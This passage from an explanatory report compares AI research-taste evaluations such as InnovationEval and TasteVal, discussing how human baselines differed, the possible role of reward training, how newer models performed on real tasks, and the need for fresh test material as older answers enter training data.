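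A lack of feedback doesn't explain the InnovationEval results, because the agents could measure their progress. The need for invention is more relevant. On TasteVal, models could match the experts by combining published techniques. GPT-5.6 Sol apparently did much the same in InnovationEval, but that approach brought only a small part of the gain.

The human baselines also differed greatly. A TasteVal expert had 40 hours on one processor, whereas the researchers in the shadow evaluations had spent months on their papers and used far more compute than the agents. If Jaffe and Sherburn's experts had taken on the TabPFN question with six days and the same budget, some of their papers might have been rejected too. Without such a comparison, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from weaker judgement and how much from a harder task.

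People set the main question in all three tests, so choice of problem contributes less than it may seem to. But an open question contains many smaller ones, such as which traits to study or how to show that an alarm works. TasteVal's designers settled most of these in advance by supplying the data and the score.

The overall pattern is what we would expect if reward training had produced much of the recent progress, because developers can apply it most easily where a program can check the result. But none of these studies compared a model before and after reward training. Kapoor and Narayanan say the next step is to measure how quickly more targeted training and better agent software can overcome the weaknesses they found.

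### Newer models

Newer models do much better on TasteVal than Opus 4.8 and might also do better on open questions. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models, including the two in the title, tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The tasks did not require devising a new training method, so they are only indirect evidence about research taste.

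Epoch plans to repeat InnovationEval with more targets, but does not appear to have published another round by early December. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5 on a larger set of papers. Each new round needs new material, because newer models may have been trained on the old answers. SDPO has probably been in the training data since GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, and the personality paper is now public.
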